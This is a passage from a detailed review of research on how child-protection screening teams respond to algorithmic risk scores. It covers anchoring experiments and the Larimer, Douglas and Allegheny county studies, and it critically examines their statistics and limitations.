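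The number had a stronger effect when it came first. On average, people who saw it before the background moved about 51 percent of the way from the number to the true answer, compared with 68 percent for people who saw it afterwards. The paper gives an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.8, so the exact size is uncertain. The direction of the effect supports the concern about investigators who receive a score with the assignment. Reading the referral first might protect them somewhat, even if they wrote nothing down.

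To see what happens after people commit to an answer, researchers often calculate how far they move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a worker puts a family's risk at 20 percent, sees a score that implies 60 percent and settles on 40 percent, the worker has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points toward the score, so the weight is 20 / 40, or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the worker stayed at 20 percent and 1 if the worker moved to 60 percent.

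*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how much weight pathology experts gave an AI system's advice by having them estimate the percentage of tumour cells both with and without it. The average weight was 0.51, so the experts' own estimates and the system's had about equal influence. The paper calls this a moderate anchoring effect, although averaging the two would be sensible if they were equally good. The advice had more influence under time pressure, which would matter more for screeners than for investigators.

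These experts had their own estimates and still moved halfway to the system's. The lawyers in Trail's survey also moved, though their first answers remained the best predictor of their second ones. The facts of the case had not changed, so a fair reader would also have stayed close to the first answer, and the result doesn't show that the lawyers were being stubborn.

Green and Chen's participants were slightly more accurate when they judged before seeing the model's forecast. If committing to an answer made people defend it, we would expect them to have used the model less well in that format. Across the formats, groups that matched the model's forecast more often were also more accurate, so the most accurate group is unlikely to have been unusually resistant to it. But participants' final forecasts were still worse than the model's, so on average they would have done better to follow it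 more closely.

Judging first also reduced racial differences in how people used the model. Green and Chen looked at defendants for whom the model predicted a higher risk than people did without it. Participants who saw the model's forecast before judging gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants but only 0.12 for white defendants, so they raised their risk estimates much more readily for black defendants. This gap in weight was 0.38, compared with 0.07 among participants who judged first.

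Part of that reduction could come from how it was measured. For people who judged first, the researchers calculated the weight from each person's own first forecast, so the calculation would not reflect any first forecasts that were already too high for black defendants. Another comparison avoids this problem because it uses only the gap between final forecasts and the model's. When participants saw the model's forecast before judging, their final forecasts departed upwards from it by 2.3 percentage points more for black than for white defendants. When they judged first, the difference was 0.6 points.

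Recording a first judgement also lets an agency show the score in only some cases. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), each participant forecast the risk of 50 defendants. One version of the software displayed the model's forecast only when it predicted that the model's forecast would be more accurate than the participant's. To do this, an agency would need to know how accurate its workers were on past cases, which is difficult when their decisions affect the outcome.

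An experiment with three groups of caseworkers could separate the effects of order and commitment. One group would see the score before reading the file, another would see it after, and a third would read the file and write down a judgement before seeing the score. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of order, and comparing the last two would show the effect of commitment. Existing results suggest that seeing the score late is better than seeing it early. They give little sign that people cling to a judgement they have written down, and they don't suggest that writing one down stops the score from influencing the final judgement.

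### What written cases leave out

Participants in these experiments had little to lose from mistakes. In Green and Chen's study, a participant lost five cents for a completely wrong forecast. In real casework, however, a screener who closes a referral may later learn that the child died, and an investigator may have to justify a finding in court. Fear of blame could make a real worker follow a high score more closely than a survey participant would, but having to give reasons could make the worker check the score more carefully.

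Most of Green and Chen's participants also had a simpler task than a caseworker. They estimated a risk, but a decision to remove a child must also weigh the harm of separating the family. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that people could make better forecasts without making better decisions if scores lead them to focus on reducing risk and give less weight to other values.

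*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which a judge deciding whether to release defendants before trial received risk scores and a recommendation in a randomly chosen set of real cases. The paper describes it as the first experiment of its kind. Earlier studies of how scores affect judges had used either observational data or hypothetical vignettes.

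Participants in the vignette studies also worked alone, while Larimer's screeners decide as a team. A sceptical colleague could talk the others out of relying on a score, or the supervisor could discourage them from arguing for a lower risk by mentioning a high score.

For investigators, the survey's most serious gap is that it leaves out the home visit. Everyone read the same text about Jonas, and nobody could choose to open a cupboard, interview a neighbour or ask the mother a leading question. The survey would therefore miss any effect of the score on what evidence people collect, as would a study that used a recorded visit.

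The experiments were also short, and people may treat a tool differently after months of use. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, so it could grow as caseworkers get used to a score. But Green and Chen cite research on courts in Kentucky and Virginia, where judges often overrode risk assessments that recommended release and relied on the assessments less over time.

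*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes a design for measuring such changes. Some decision-makers would always have the algorithm, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it partway through. If workers kept judging families the same way after they stopped seeing scores, hiding the score on a new case would not restore the judgement they would have made before the tool existed.

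## Do screening teams decide differently when the score is shown?

Researchers have compared real screening decisions made with and without a score in three American counties. In all three, teams of caseworkers made the decisions and did not have to follow the score. The strongest evidence comes from Larimer County, where showing the score did not change how many families the teams investigated but seems to have changed which ones.

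### The Larimer trial

Grimon and Mills assigned each household according to the mother, because the other people in a home often change. Households kept their assignment across reports. The average child in the trial appeared in 2.2 reports, so screening teams would otherwise have eventually seen the scores of many control families.

Workers could choose whether to open the tool. They recorded a score for 73 percent of the children who had one available, and they probably looked at some other scores without recording them. Grimon and Mills counted every child in the treatment group as treated, whether or not the team had looked at the score. If they had counted only the children whose scores teams looked at, and teams had looked mainly at worrying cases, the treated children would have seemed worse off from the start.

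Teams screened in about 30 percent of children whether or not they saw the scores, and they spent about as long on each referral. Seeing a high score did not make them more likely to investigate. When scores were hidden, the screen-in rate was almost the same for children with the lowest scores as for those with the highest, and these rates changed little when teams could see the scores.

Teams may still have had reasons for their choices. The new allegation, which isn't part of the Larimer score, often determines the decision. Many high-scoring families also had an open case. Within the past year, the agency had investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest scores, so another visit might have added little.

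To find out whether the choices had improved, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state. They counted six kinds of visit that doctors associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor. They put each count on a common scale:

z = (child's number of visits − control group's average) / control group's standard deviation

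They then averaged each child's six values and rescaled the average to get what they call the harm index. A rare kind of visit, such as one for confirmed maltreatment, therefore counts as much as a common kind.

The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were available. If the scores had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up in 4.6 percent of such trials (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children.

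| Kind of hospital visit | Average per child without scores | Change with scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13 percent | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21 percent | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12 percent | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure | 0.079 | −44 percent | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34 percent | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16 percent | 0.585 |

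All six kinds became less common, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The six declines are also not independent evidence, because a single visit can count in several rows. The 21 percent fall in injury admissions is about three fewer admissions per 100 children.

Much of the improvement came from a few children with very many visits. In the control group, 1.5 percent of children had an index in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample. Access to scores cut that share by 60 percent, or about 20 fewer children. The p-value for this result is 0.004, but Grimon and Mills had not planned the test in advance.

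For 11 percent of the treatment group, teams tried to open the score but could not because the tool was temporarily down. Those children fared about the same as the control group, as would be expected if the scores caused the improvement. But there were too few of them for the comparison to detect an effect of the size found in the main trial.

### How a score can matter when nobody follows it

Suppose 100 children have a score of 12 and 20 of them are in danger. Without seeing the score, a team investigates 30 of the children, including 8 of those in danger. When it sees the score, it still investigates 30, but including 12 of those in danger. The screen-in rate is 30 percent both times, but the team misses 8 endangered children instead of 12. Someone who checked only whether high scores led to more investigations would conclude that the tool had no effect.

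Grimon and Mills looked for this kind of change among the children whom teams screened out. The agency did not investigate those reports, so an investigation could not have made the children safer. Their harm index was still 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had seen scores. Because of random assignment, the children reported to teams with and without scores faced about the same danger at first. If the children screened out were safer, teams with scores must have screened in more of the children at risk. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimate was similar but less precise for children whom the agency never investigated during the trial.

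Past hospital visits show the same pattern. Screening teams could not see medical records. Among children in the top quarter of scores, when teams did not see the score, the children they investigated were 0.24 standard deviations lower on the index of earlier harm than the children they screened out. When teams saw the score, the two groups were about equal. By this measure, the scores helped teams stop passing over the children with the most hospital visits but did not lead teams to favour them. Investigators also recorded more injuries among the children they visited.

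Better screening choices can only reduce harm if investigations help, and the figures imply that they helped a lot. About 70 percent of children were screened out, so if their underlying danger fell by 0.06 standard deviations, the danger among the other 30 percent must have risen by 0.06 × 70 / 30, or 0.14. But the index for the whole treatment group fell by 0.05, so the investigated children ended up with slightly less harm than those investigated in the control group. Investigations must therefore have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child than they did without scores. That is possible if visits do the most good in the most dangerous homes, but all of these inputs are uncertain.

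Grimon and Mills used a language model to sort teams' notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics whether a team could see a score. The AUC was about 0.55, only a little better than guessing, so showing the score changed the discussions only slightly. Teams that could see scores were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody. They were also 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "prior", "new" or "immediate", which suggests they were comparing the current report with the family's past.

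Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. A team that sees a score of 17 and knows it reflects old referrals might ask whether the latest call describes a new problem or the same one. Nearly all of the fall in harm occurred in difficult cases, identified by a question mark or a word like "unclear" in the child's notes. These cases made up about half of the children, though they also had more harm to reduce.

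In a September 2022 update to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists record the plans for their experiments, Grimon and Mills wrote that they were particularly interested in words about the severity of the current allegation. The differences they later reported were instead in words about family structure and time.

The benefit may have come from opening the tool rather than from the number itself, since any tool that displays a score for every child could remind a team to consider all the siblings and their history. The original plan could have separated these two effects by including a group of families for whom teams would see an explanation of the risk without a score. The agency asked for a simpler trial, and the researchers dropped that group.

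Screening rates were roughly flat across scores, which is evidence against strong anchoring or automation bias in these teams. If they had deferred to the score, they would have investigated more of the children who scored 20 and fewer of those who scored 1. But opposite reactions among workers could cancel out in the average, and these teams had heard the whole allegation before they saw the score.

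### Weak points in the Larimer evidence

Only 170 children in the sample, or 3.6 percent, were Black. In the control group, teams screened in Black children about 20 percentage points more often than others. Among children with below-average scores, the gap was 43 points in Grimon and Mills's regression, although their text gives it as 60. With scores available, the gap among these children almost disappeared. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

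But some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Since an average referral lists more than two children and siblings share a decision, 23 children could come from only about ten families. In the version of the test that Grimon and Mills had registered in advance, which uses the full scale from 1 to 20, the gap narrowed by 13 points with a standard error of 11, so the reduction was no longer statistically significant.

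The estimates for differences in harm are also imprecise. The gaps between Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and everyone else narrowed by 55 to 82 percent, but chance could explain each change. Grimon and Mills reported the joint result as highly significant in earlier drafts, but later traced this to a command in their statistical software that mishandled variables with the same name.

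Grimon and Mills also withdrew an earlier finding that the scores had made teams slightly less inclined to investigate high-scoring children. They had mistakenly included 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow group that did not use the tool. Their January 2025 draft reported a 29 percent fall in child injuries, while the 2026 version reported 21 percent. The direction has stayed the same, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

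Random assignment was also imperfect. A coding error made some children's chance of assignment depend on how many siblings they had, and the analysis corrects for this. The researchers also removed 238 children whose original assignment had been overwritten. Another 80 children in the control group had scores available because their families had changed. If the children who switched groups had all avoided hospital, the fall in the harm index would have been 0.041, with a p-value of 0.101.

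The result also depends on how harm is measured. The registry update listed the hospital outcomes but not the combined index. It was made six months after the trial ended, though before the researchers received the records. When the researchers instead count each relevant visit once, without giving rare ones extra weight, visits fall by 13 percent with a p-value of 0.100. Scores probably reduced harm in Larimer, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

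### Would the score alone have done better?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided which families to investigate, because state law determines the decision on some referrals regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of control-group children with the highest scores.

The records show the outcome for children about whom the team and this rule would have agreed. For children whom the team investigated and the rule would have left out, Grimon and Mills assumed that losing the investigation would have done no harm. This favours the algorithm. For children whom the team left out and the rule would have investigated, they calculated

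harm if investigated = max(*y* − *R*, *H*)

where *y* is the child's actual harm index, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation and *H* is the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits. If *R* is 0.5, a child with an index of 1.2 would drop to 0.7, while a child who never went to hospital would stay at *H*.

Even with the favourable assumption, the rule did slightly worse than teams that could see scores if an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. One standard deviation is about twice the gap between foster children and others, so a larger benefit is hard to believe. However, the difference between the rule and the teams could be due to chance, and the method relies on *R* being the same for every child.

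A less drastic policy would keep the teams but require them to investigate the children with the highest scores. To test this, Grimon and Mills looked at children who scored 20 but whom teams had screened out. When teams could not see the scores, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see them, the figure was only about 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the difference). A requirement might have helped the teams without scores, but the teams with scores had already found most of the endangered children it would have caught.

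Using the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, whether or not the teams saw the scores. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the additional investigations would have made those children safer.

Their conclusion that people and the algorithm work better together is therefore plausible. But the evidence that the combination does better than the algorithm alone is weaker than the evidence that it does better than people alone.

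### The Douglas County trial

Douglas County started its own trial in February 2019 and planned to run it for a year, according to the tool's public page, the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the trial in a 2022 working paper and published the results in 2025. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the county that all three co-wrote, describes how the trial worked.

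The county randomly decided, for each team on each day, whether the team could see scores. Teams with access opened the score only after making a preliminary decision, as the county required.

Eiermann and colleagues report that seeing the scores made teams slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They suggest that workers worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. Reversals appear to have been rare. In the teams' recorded discussions, a high score changed the outcome in only two cases.

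The scores also cut the time spent on each referral by about 5 percent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' (2024) summary of the working paper's estimate. In the meetings that Eiermann and colleagues recorded, teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral, so the saving would be a little over half a minute.

The trial could provide much less evidence on whether children became safer. In Larimer, a family kept its assignment, but in Douglas each new report could go to a team with a different assignment. If half of the teams could see scores, a family reported three times would have an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) of having its score shown at least once. Most referrals concern previously reported families. After a year, few frequently reported families would still have scores that no team had seen, so any difference in later harm would be hard to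 detect.

This problem matters less when measuring the immediate decision, because researchers can still compare what teams with and without access to the score did on the same day. But workers might still remember a score from a family's previous report. Grimon and Mills avoided this by excluding 251 children whose scores teams could have seen during a pilot phase.

The pandemic was the other difficulty. A year-long trial that began in February 2019 would have ended just before it, so researchers would have been counting later reports and removals while schools were closed and teachers saw fewer children. The county also moved its screening meetings online. Grimon and Mills conclude that these disruptions and the repeated assignment left the Douglas trial too weak to detect effects on what happened to children later.

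### Morning and afternoon sessions

The third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), uses a fault in the computer system of a large, unnamed county in the western United States. In December 2021, the county introduced a tool much like Larimer's, but the system could display scores in morning screening sessions and not in afternoon ones.

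A supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss as many as four referrals. They could screen a referral out, send it for an informal family assessment or open a formal investigation. The tool showed a score from 1 to 20, one of five risk categories and a colour from green to red. The county told supervisors to treat the score as extra information and otherwise hold the discussion as before.

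Nobody assigned families to mornings or afternoons at random. After the tool arrived, teams screened in 48 percent of children in the morning and 37 percent in the afternoon. The score might have caused that gap, but morning teams might also have received more serious calls. The usual solution is to subtract any gap that already existed:

effect = (morning after − morning before) − (afternoon after − afternoon before)

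This is called a difference-in-differences design, and Haim and Vaithianathan describe it as their main method. It requires knowing which sessions before the tool's introduction took place in the morning. The timestamps from that period were too unreliable to show this, and the researchers say in their discussion of limitations that they could not carry out such a design. Their regressions adjust for the supervisor, the date, the family and the type of report, but have no separate term for morning sessions, so a lasting difference between morning and afternoon teams could look like an effect of the score.

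The study is also smaller than it first appears. The full dataset has about 130,000 observations, each representing one child on one referral. The regression on whether a score was available uses 22,792 of them, and the regression on whether a team actually used the score uses 6,845. Adding up the coefficients in the versions with the most adjustments gives these changes in the screen-in rate:

| Risk category | Score available | Team used the score |
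|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Low | −4.0 points | −9.1 points |
| Medium | −2.2 points | −8.6 points |
| High | +4.8 points | −4.2 points |
| Very high | +1.6 points | −1.7 points |

Both columns in the tables suggest that teams screened in fewer low-risk referrals, although the 3.7-point fall for the lowest category is not statistically significant. The abstract and conclusions also describe a decrease, but one sentence in the paper attributes the overall effect to more investigations of low-risk families.

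The first column is the better guide, because supervisors chose when to open the tool and may have done so for unusual cases. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the scores had no effect on high-risk referrals. But they do not emphasise that, in this column, the changes for high-risk and very-low-risk referrals differ by a statistically significant 8.5 points. Making scores available therefore seems to have brought decisions somewhat closer to the scores. It is less clear whether this raised the screen-in rate for high-risk referrals by themselves, since the paper gives no test of the 4.8-point rise.

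The results on the type of response are harder to accept. According to the abstract, access to scores moved some cases from formal investigation to informal assessment. But in the most fully adjusted regressions, access to scores reduced informal assessments of very-low-risk families by 4.9 points and barely changed formal investigations, so most of the families spared a visit would otherwise have had an informal assessment.

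Other comparisons also conflict. In one table, children were 3.2 percentage points less likely to appear in another report within about two years if the team had used the score. In a second table, based on a different sample, they were about 5 points more likely. Neither comparison accounts for why a team chose to open the tool.

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even as teams used the tool more. They suggest that screeners had either learned from the tool or begun to ignore it, or that its predictions had become less accurate. They give no month-by-month estimates, so the size and timing of the decline are unknown. In Larimer, by contrast, the fall in harm was similar for children first reported in each of the first three quarters of the sample. It disappeared for those first reported in the last quarter, but there was little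 time left to record their hospital visits.

The way the score was displayed may also have influenced decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just above and just below the boundaries between risk categories, where families have almost the same predicted risk but a different label and colour. Teams screened in more referrals and opened more formal investigations just above the boundary between high and very high, where orange turns to red. But they screened in fewer referrals just above the boundary between very low and low, which makes little sense if workers read a higher category as a warning. Most of the other boundaries had no clear effect, so the increase at red could be partly chance.

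### Where the studies agree and conflict

None of the three studies shows teams simply following the score. Screening changed only slightly in all three, and teams kept investigating some low-scoring families and closing referrals on some high-scoring ones. Larimer's flat pattern was not unusual. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, families in the highest risk category were the least likely to be screened in when no score was available, after adjusting for other differences.

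| | Larimer | Douglas | Haim and Vaithianathan's county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had scores shown | Random households | Random teams on a given day | Morning sessions |
| When teams saw the score | Before deliberating | After a preliminary decision | During the meeting |
| Low-risk screen-ins | Little change | Little change | Slightly fewer |
| High-risk screen-ins | Little change | Slightly more | Unclear, perhaps more |
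| Later harm to children | Probably less | Too little data | Conflicting results |

The findings differ mainly on which scores changed decisions. The order of the discussion might explain part of this difference. Larimer teams saw the score before deliberating, so it could influence which questions they asked. Douglas teams saw the score only after reaching a view, when its most obvious use was to check for a mistake. Workers who feared missing a dangerous case would then react mainly to high scores. But the counties also differed in their families, staff and workloads, and no field trial has randomly varied when teams see the score.

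Supervisors reacted more strongly to high scores in a trial in Northampton County, where they decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 child referrals there over 14 months. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened. The flat pattern in Larimer therefore does not apply to child protection staff in general.

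The researchers also disagree about how much weight scores should have. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicted removals better than the screening teams' decisions did. They suggest that agencies could investigate high-risk referrals by default and ask teams to give reasons for any override. Grimon and Mills found that once teams could see the scores, there was little to gain from requiring investigations of high-scoring referrals.

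The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes, removal in the first and harm in the second. The model was built to predict removal, but a screening team has to decide whether a visit would help. A family the agency investigated last month may be likely to lose a child and still gain nothing from another visit. A successful investigation can also prevent a removal, which would make the team's decision to investigate look like a poor prediction.

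Haim and Vaithianathan's favourable view of the tool is not independent, because Vaithianathan's centre develops these models. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, but their trial belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan helps lead, and her centre supplied the scores and the random assignments. Eiermann and colleagues, who include the three evaluators of the Douglas trial, say they took no part in developing its tool.

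## What do workers do when a score disagrees with them or is wrong?

In the Colorado trials, seeing a score changed few screening decisions. Eiermann and colleagues looked for the reason in recordings of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, where caseworkers discussed 207 referrals. The recordings captured what teams said when they opened a score. Earlier research on these tools had mostly compared statistics. The main exception the paper cites is a study in which Cheng and colleagues (2022) asked caseworkers to look back on how they had used scores.

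The county filmed 52 meetings soon after it introduced its tool, but 11 of the recordings did not save properly. Teams spent an average of about three minutes on a family's history, four and a half on the new report and three on a first discussion. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, so they already had a decision to compare it with.

### How teams reacted to the score

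When the score matched their decision, teams said so and moved on to the next referral. One worker said that a low score after a decision to screen out "makes sense". Another said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". The researchers found no case of a team questioning a score that matched its decision.

Teams dismissed scores in the middle of the scale. One team could not decide whether a complex referral justified an investigation, opened the score and found an 8, which did not help. In a different discussion, a worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". Another worker called such scores "useless".

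This happened partly because the teams misread the uneven scale. In Douglas County at the time, a score below 9 meant a less than 5 percent chance of removal, and even a 20 meant only a 35 percent chance. An 8 was therefore fairly reassuring about removal, but workers could not tell from it whether the allegation called for a visit. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams, like those in Larimer, discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

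Teams talked most about scores that surprised them. Some workers made a game of guessing the score before they saw it. In one meeting, a worker guessed 8 and the score was 15. After hearing that the family had little history, the worker decided to "stick with 8".

Workers often attribute a surprising score to old records. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns, including a parent's substance use, were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Workers used the same argument about low scores. In a case where a child had been hurt in an altercation with their mother, a worker speculated that the family would have scored 1 without a record, because the tool could not take the injury into account.

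Other workers thought the tool gave certain facts too much weight. One report alleged that two parents abused alcohol but added that they had been sober for two weeks. The team thought the score was high "probably because of the alcohol". Teams also pointed to circumstances missing from the data. They justified four decisions to screen out on the grounds that the family was already in contact with social workers or that a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. In another case, they thought the score reflected old allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight.

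Only two decisions changed, both after high scores. In the first, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one worker brought up the child's lacerations again, which could have come from scratching or from abuse, and the team reversed its decision. In the second, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker was no longer comfortable with that decision. The team alerted the colleagues reviewing the open referral and proposed merging the two into one investigation.

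The first reversal looks like a sound use of the score. The worker still treated the lacerations as inconclusive, and a higher risk gives a team more reason to visit when the evidence is unclear.

### How much can 207 referrals show?

Only some of the teams could see a score, so dividing the two reversals by all 207 referrals, which gives about 1 percent, underestimates how often workers change their minds after seeing one. If those teams saw scores for 100 referrals, for example, the rate would be 2 percent, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent.

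Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate families with higher scores, and found no significant link. In their logistic regression, the log odds of screening in changed by an estimated −0.02 with each extra point of the score (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). But the plausible values run from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point, which could add up to a large difference across the scale. If teams screened in 40 percent of the families that scored 5, the estimate would be compatible with anything from 20 to 54 percent of the families that scored 15.

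Even a precise estimate of zero would not show that scores rarely led teams to reconsider, though the researchers treat this result as confirmation that they did not. If Douglas teams without scores had tended to screen out high-risk families, as teams did in Haim and Vaithianathan's county, scores could have led them to investigate more of those families and there could still have been no link between scores and final decisions. The two reversals are better evidence, because the transcripts record the team's decision before and after it saw the score.

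A yes-or-no decision can also hide a change in the estimate behind it. Suppose a team thinks a child has a 5 percent chance of removal, then sees a score of 20, which in Douglas County meant a 35 percent chance. The team moves its estimate halfway toward that figure, to 20 percent. If it investigates only when the chance is above 25 percent, its decision stays the same. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also moved about halfway on average, but they gave their answers as percentages, so the change was visible.

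The workers also knew that researchers would study the recordings, and one said "this is why they're watching us". Eiermann and colleagues doubt that this changed much, since the workers did not know what the researchers wanted to find out and chatted freely about their private lives. The timing of the meetings is a more serious limit, because the tool was still new. Workers had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not understand what the scores meant. Teams with more experience of the tool might trust it more, or have better reasons for rejecting it.

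### Selective adherence or knowledge the model lacks?

A team that accepts the scores it agrees with and discounts the others appears to show selective adherence. But a well-informed team would do much the same if the scores that surprised it were misleading more often than the rest. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the teams' explanations were true.

| What workers said | How it compares with the facts |
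|---|---|
| The tool doesn't take the new injury into account | Correct. The Douglas model used nothing from the current report |
| The score is low because the only record is one drunk-driving charge | Partly wrong. The model had no criminal records for parents, so it missed the charge altogether |
| The score is high because of the alcohol | A guess. Workers did not know which facts counted most |
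| The family already has a social worker | A good reason not to open another case, but not a reason to think the predicted risk is wrong |

So the workers understood the tool's main weakness but were often guessing about the rest.

Workers can have a correct reason for discounting a score but apply it selectively. Families without records tend to get low scores, however serious the new report is. A low score for such a family should therefore carry little weight, whether the team wants to investigate the family or screen it out. In the transcripts, workers raised this problem when a score surprised them but not when it matched their own judgement.

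When a score agrees with the team, it makes sense for them to move on, because they have nothing left to decide and about 12 minutes per referral. The agreement does harm if it makes the team more certain than they should be. The score mostly summarises the history the team has just read, so its agreement is little extra evidence.

Workers disagreed with some scores for reasons that had little to do with risk. One team screened out a referral for suspected neglect that scored 19. A worker argued that the score was too high because the boy wasn't malnourished, had soap to wash himself and had eventually made it home from school. Those are reasons to think the allegation fell short of neglect, but they have little bearing on what the score predicts, which is whether a court will remove him from home within two years. The decision to screen out the referral could therefore have been right even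 if the score was accurate.

The transcripts do not cover what happened to the children afterwards, so they cannot be used to judge whether the teams were right to reject high scores. In Larimer, there was less harm among screened-out children with a score of 20 when teams had seen the score, which suggests that those teams had good grounds for many of their decisions to screen out high-scoring children.

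In Allegheny County, later evidence supported screeners' doubts about one kind of score. The first version of the county's tool showed the higher of two scores, one for removal and one for a new report. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019), high new-report scores fitted less well with screeners' sense of which calls to investigate. When the developers compared both scores with children's medical treatment for injuries, the new-report score seemed to add nothing to the removal score, which was another reason to drop the new-report score.

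### Screeners who doubted the score, or themselves

The Douglas teams nearly always kept their first decision. In Allegheny, screeners could not change their own ratings of a child's risk and safety once they had viewed the score, because the software locked them. The county had begun asking for these ratings when it introduced the tool. In Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation commissioned by the county, one staff member suggested leaving the ratings unlocked so that screeners could adjust their recommendations later.

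This is a single comment from surveys of a small staff. The screener may have wanted to bring the rating into line with the score, or just to add facts that turned up late. A screener can reasonably raise an estimate of long-term risk after seeing a high score. But one member of staff told the evaluators that screeners were used to "risk" meaning an imminent danger of serious harm, which the score does not measure. Changing a safety rating to match the score would confuse immediate danger with long-term risk. The lock also preserves a record of what the screener thought before seeing the score.

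Of the 18 screeners who answered the second survey, about six months after the tool's launch, half were confident that it could assess risk accurately. Thirteen had occasionally come across scores that seemed wrong, and two had done so more often. When asked what they did about such scores, nine said they told a supervisor, three said they went back to the family's records, and one said they relied on the research they had already done.

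Just over 60 percent of the workers rarely or never searched the records again after seeing a high score. Most explained that they had already searched, which is a good reason. One said that "the score stands for what is pulled", which comes close to treating the score as a substitute for the file. Three others said they had settled on a recommendation before they ran the tool, so it did not inform their decision. An average over the whole office would hide these differences.

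In November 2016, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks and Pat Gordon, a county screener with five years' experience in call screening, guessed the risk scores for two cases. Eubanks describes this in *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families* (2018), an extract from her book *Automating Inequality*. The first case involved a six-year-old who was possibly homeless and whose mother feared that someone had abused him. The second involved a 14-year-old in a cold house with a broken window, whose family had a long history with county programmes. Eubanks guessed 4 for the first and 6 for the second. The scores were 5 and 14, as Gordon had predicted.

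Gordon could evidently predict the tool's output, but she did not necessarily agree with it. She worried that a child with a fracture typical of abuse would get a low score if the family had no history. She also told Eubanks that screeners did not want the tool to do their job. Vaithianathan, who led the model's design, told Eubanks that she hoped screeners would "slightly" undermine the model, for instance by recognising that a score of 20 on a minimal allegation meant only that the family had a history.

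The county and Eubanks disagreed about what such overrides mean. In January 2018, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services responded that her piece contained many inaccuracies. Eubanks (2018) replied that, by the county's own account, staff had screened out 30 percent of the cases in the highest-risk group, which suggested to her that the tool's error rate was unacceptably high.

But an override does not prove that the score was wrong or that the screener was right. A family can be high-risk even if a call about it describes nothing worth investigating. To judge the score or the screener, researchers need cases in which they know independently that the score was wrong.

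### When the displayed score was wrong

During the first 17 months of Allegheny's tool, a technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so a parent's record could be missing from the calculation. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the consequences in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which they first published in 2020 and reanalysed in 2022. They recalculated the score each referral should have had and compared it with the one shown to the screener. They left out referrals that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

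Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so. The 2020 version compares referrals with similar displayed scores, such as 11 to 15, some of which should have been higher.

| | Screened in | Accepted for services once screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score was too low | almost 60 percent | more than half |
| All others | about 30 percent | 15 percent |

Screeners picked out many of the families whose risk the tool had understated. If they had followed the displayed score, both groups would have had the same screen-in rate. The last column is a useful check because the investigators who decided whether to open a case did not see the score.

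This shows that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but it does not show that they noticed the errors. They could still read the family's correct records in the county's database, and a screener who relied on those records and ignored the score would have produced the same pattern. Even before the tool existed, screen-in rates had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores that referrals would have received. The county itself seems to have discovered the fault some time after the launch. The researchers suggest that screeners might have caught it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score.

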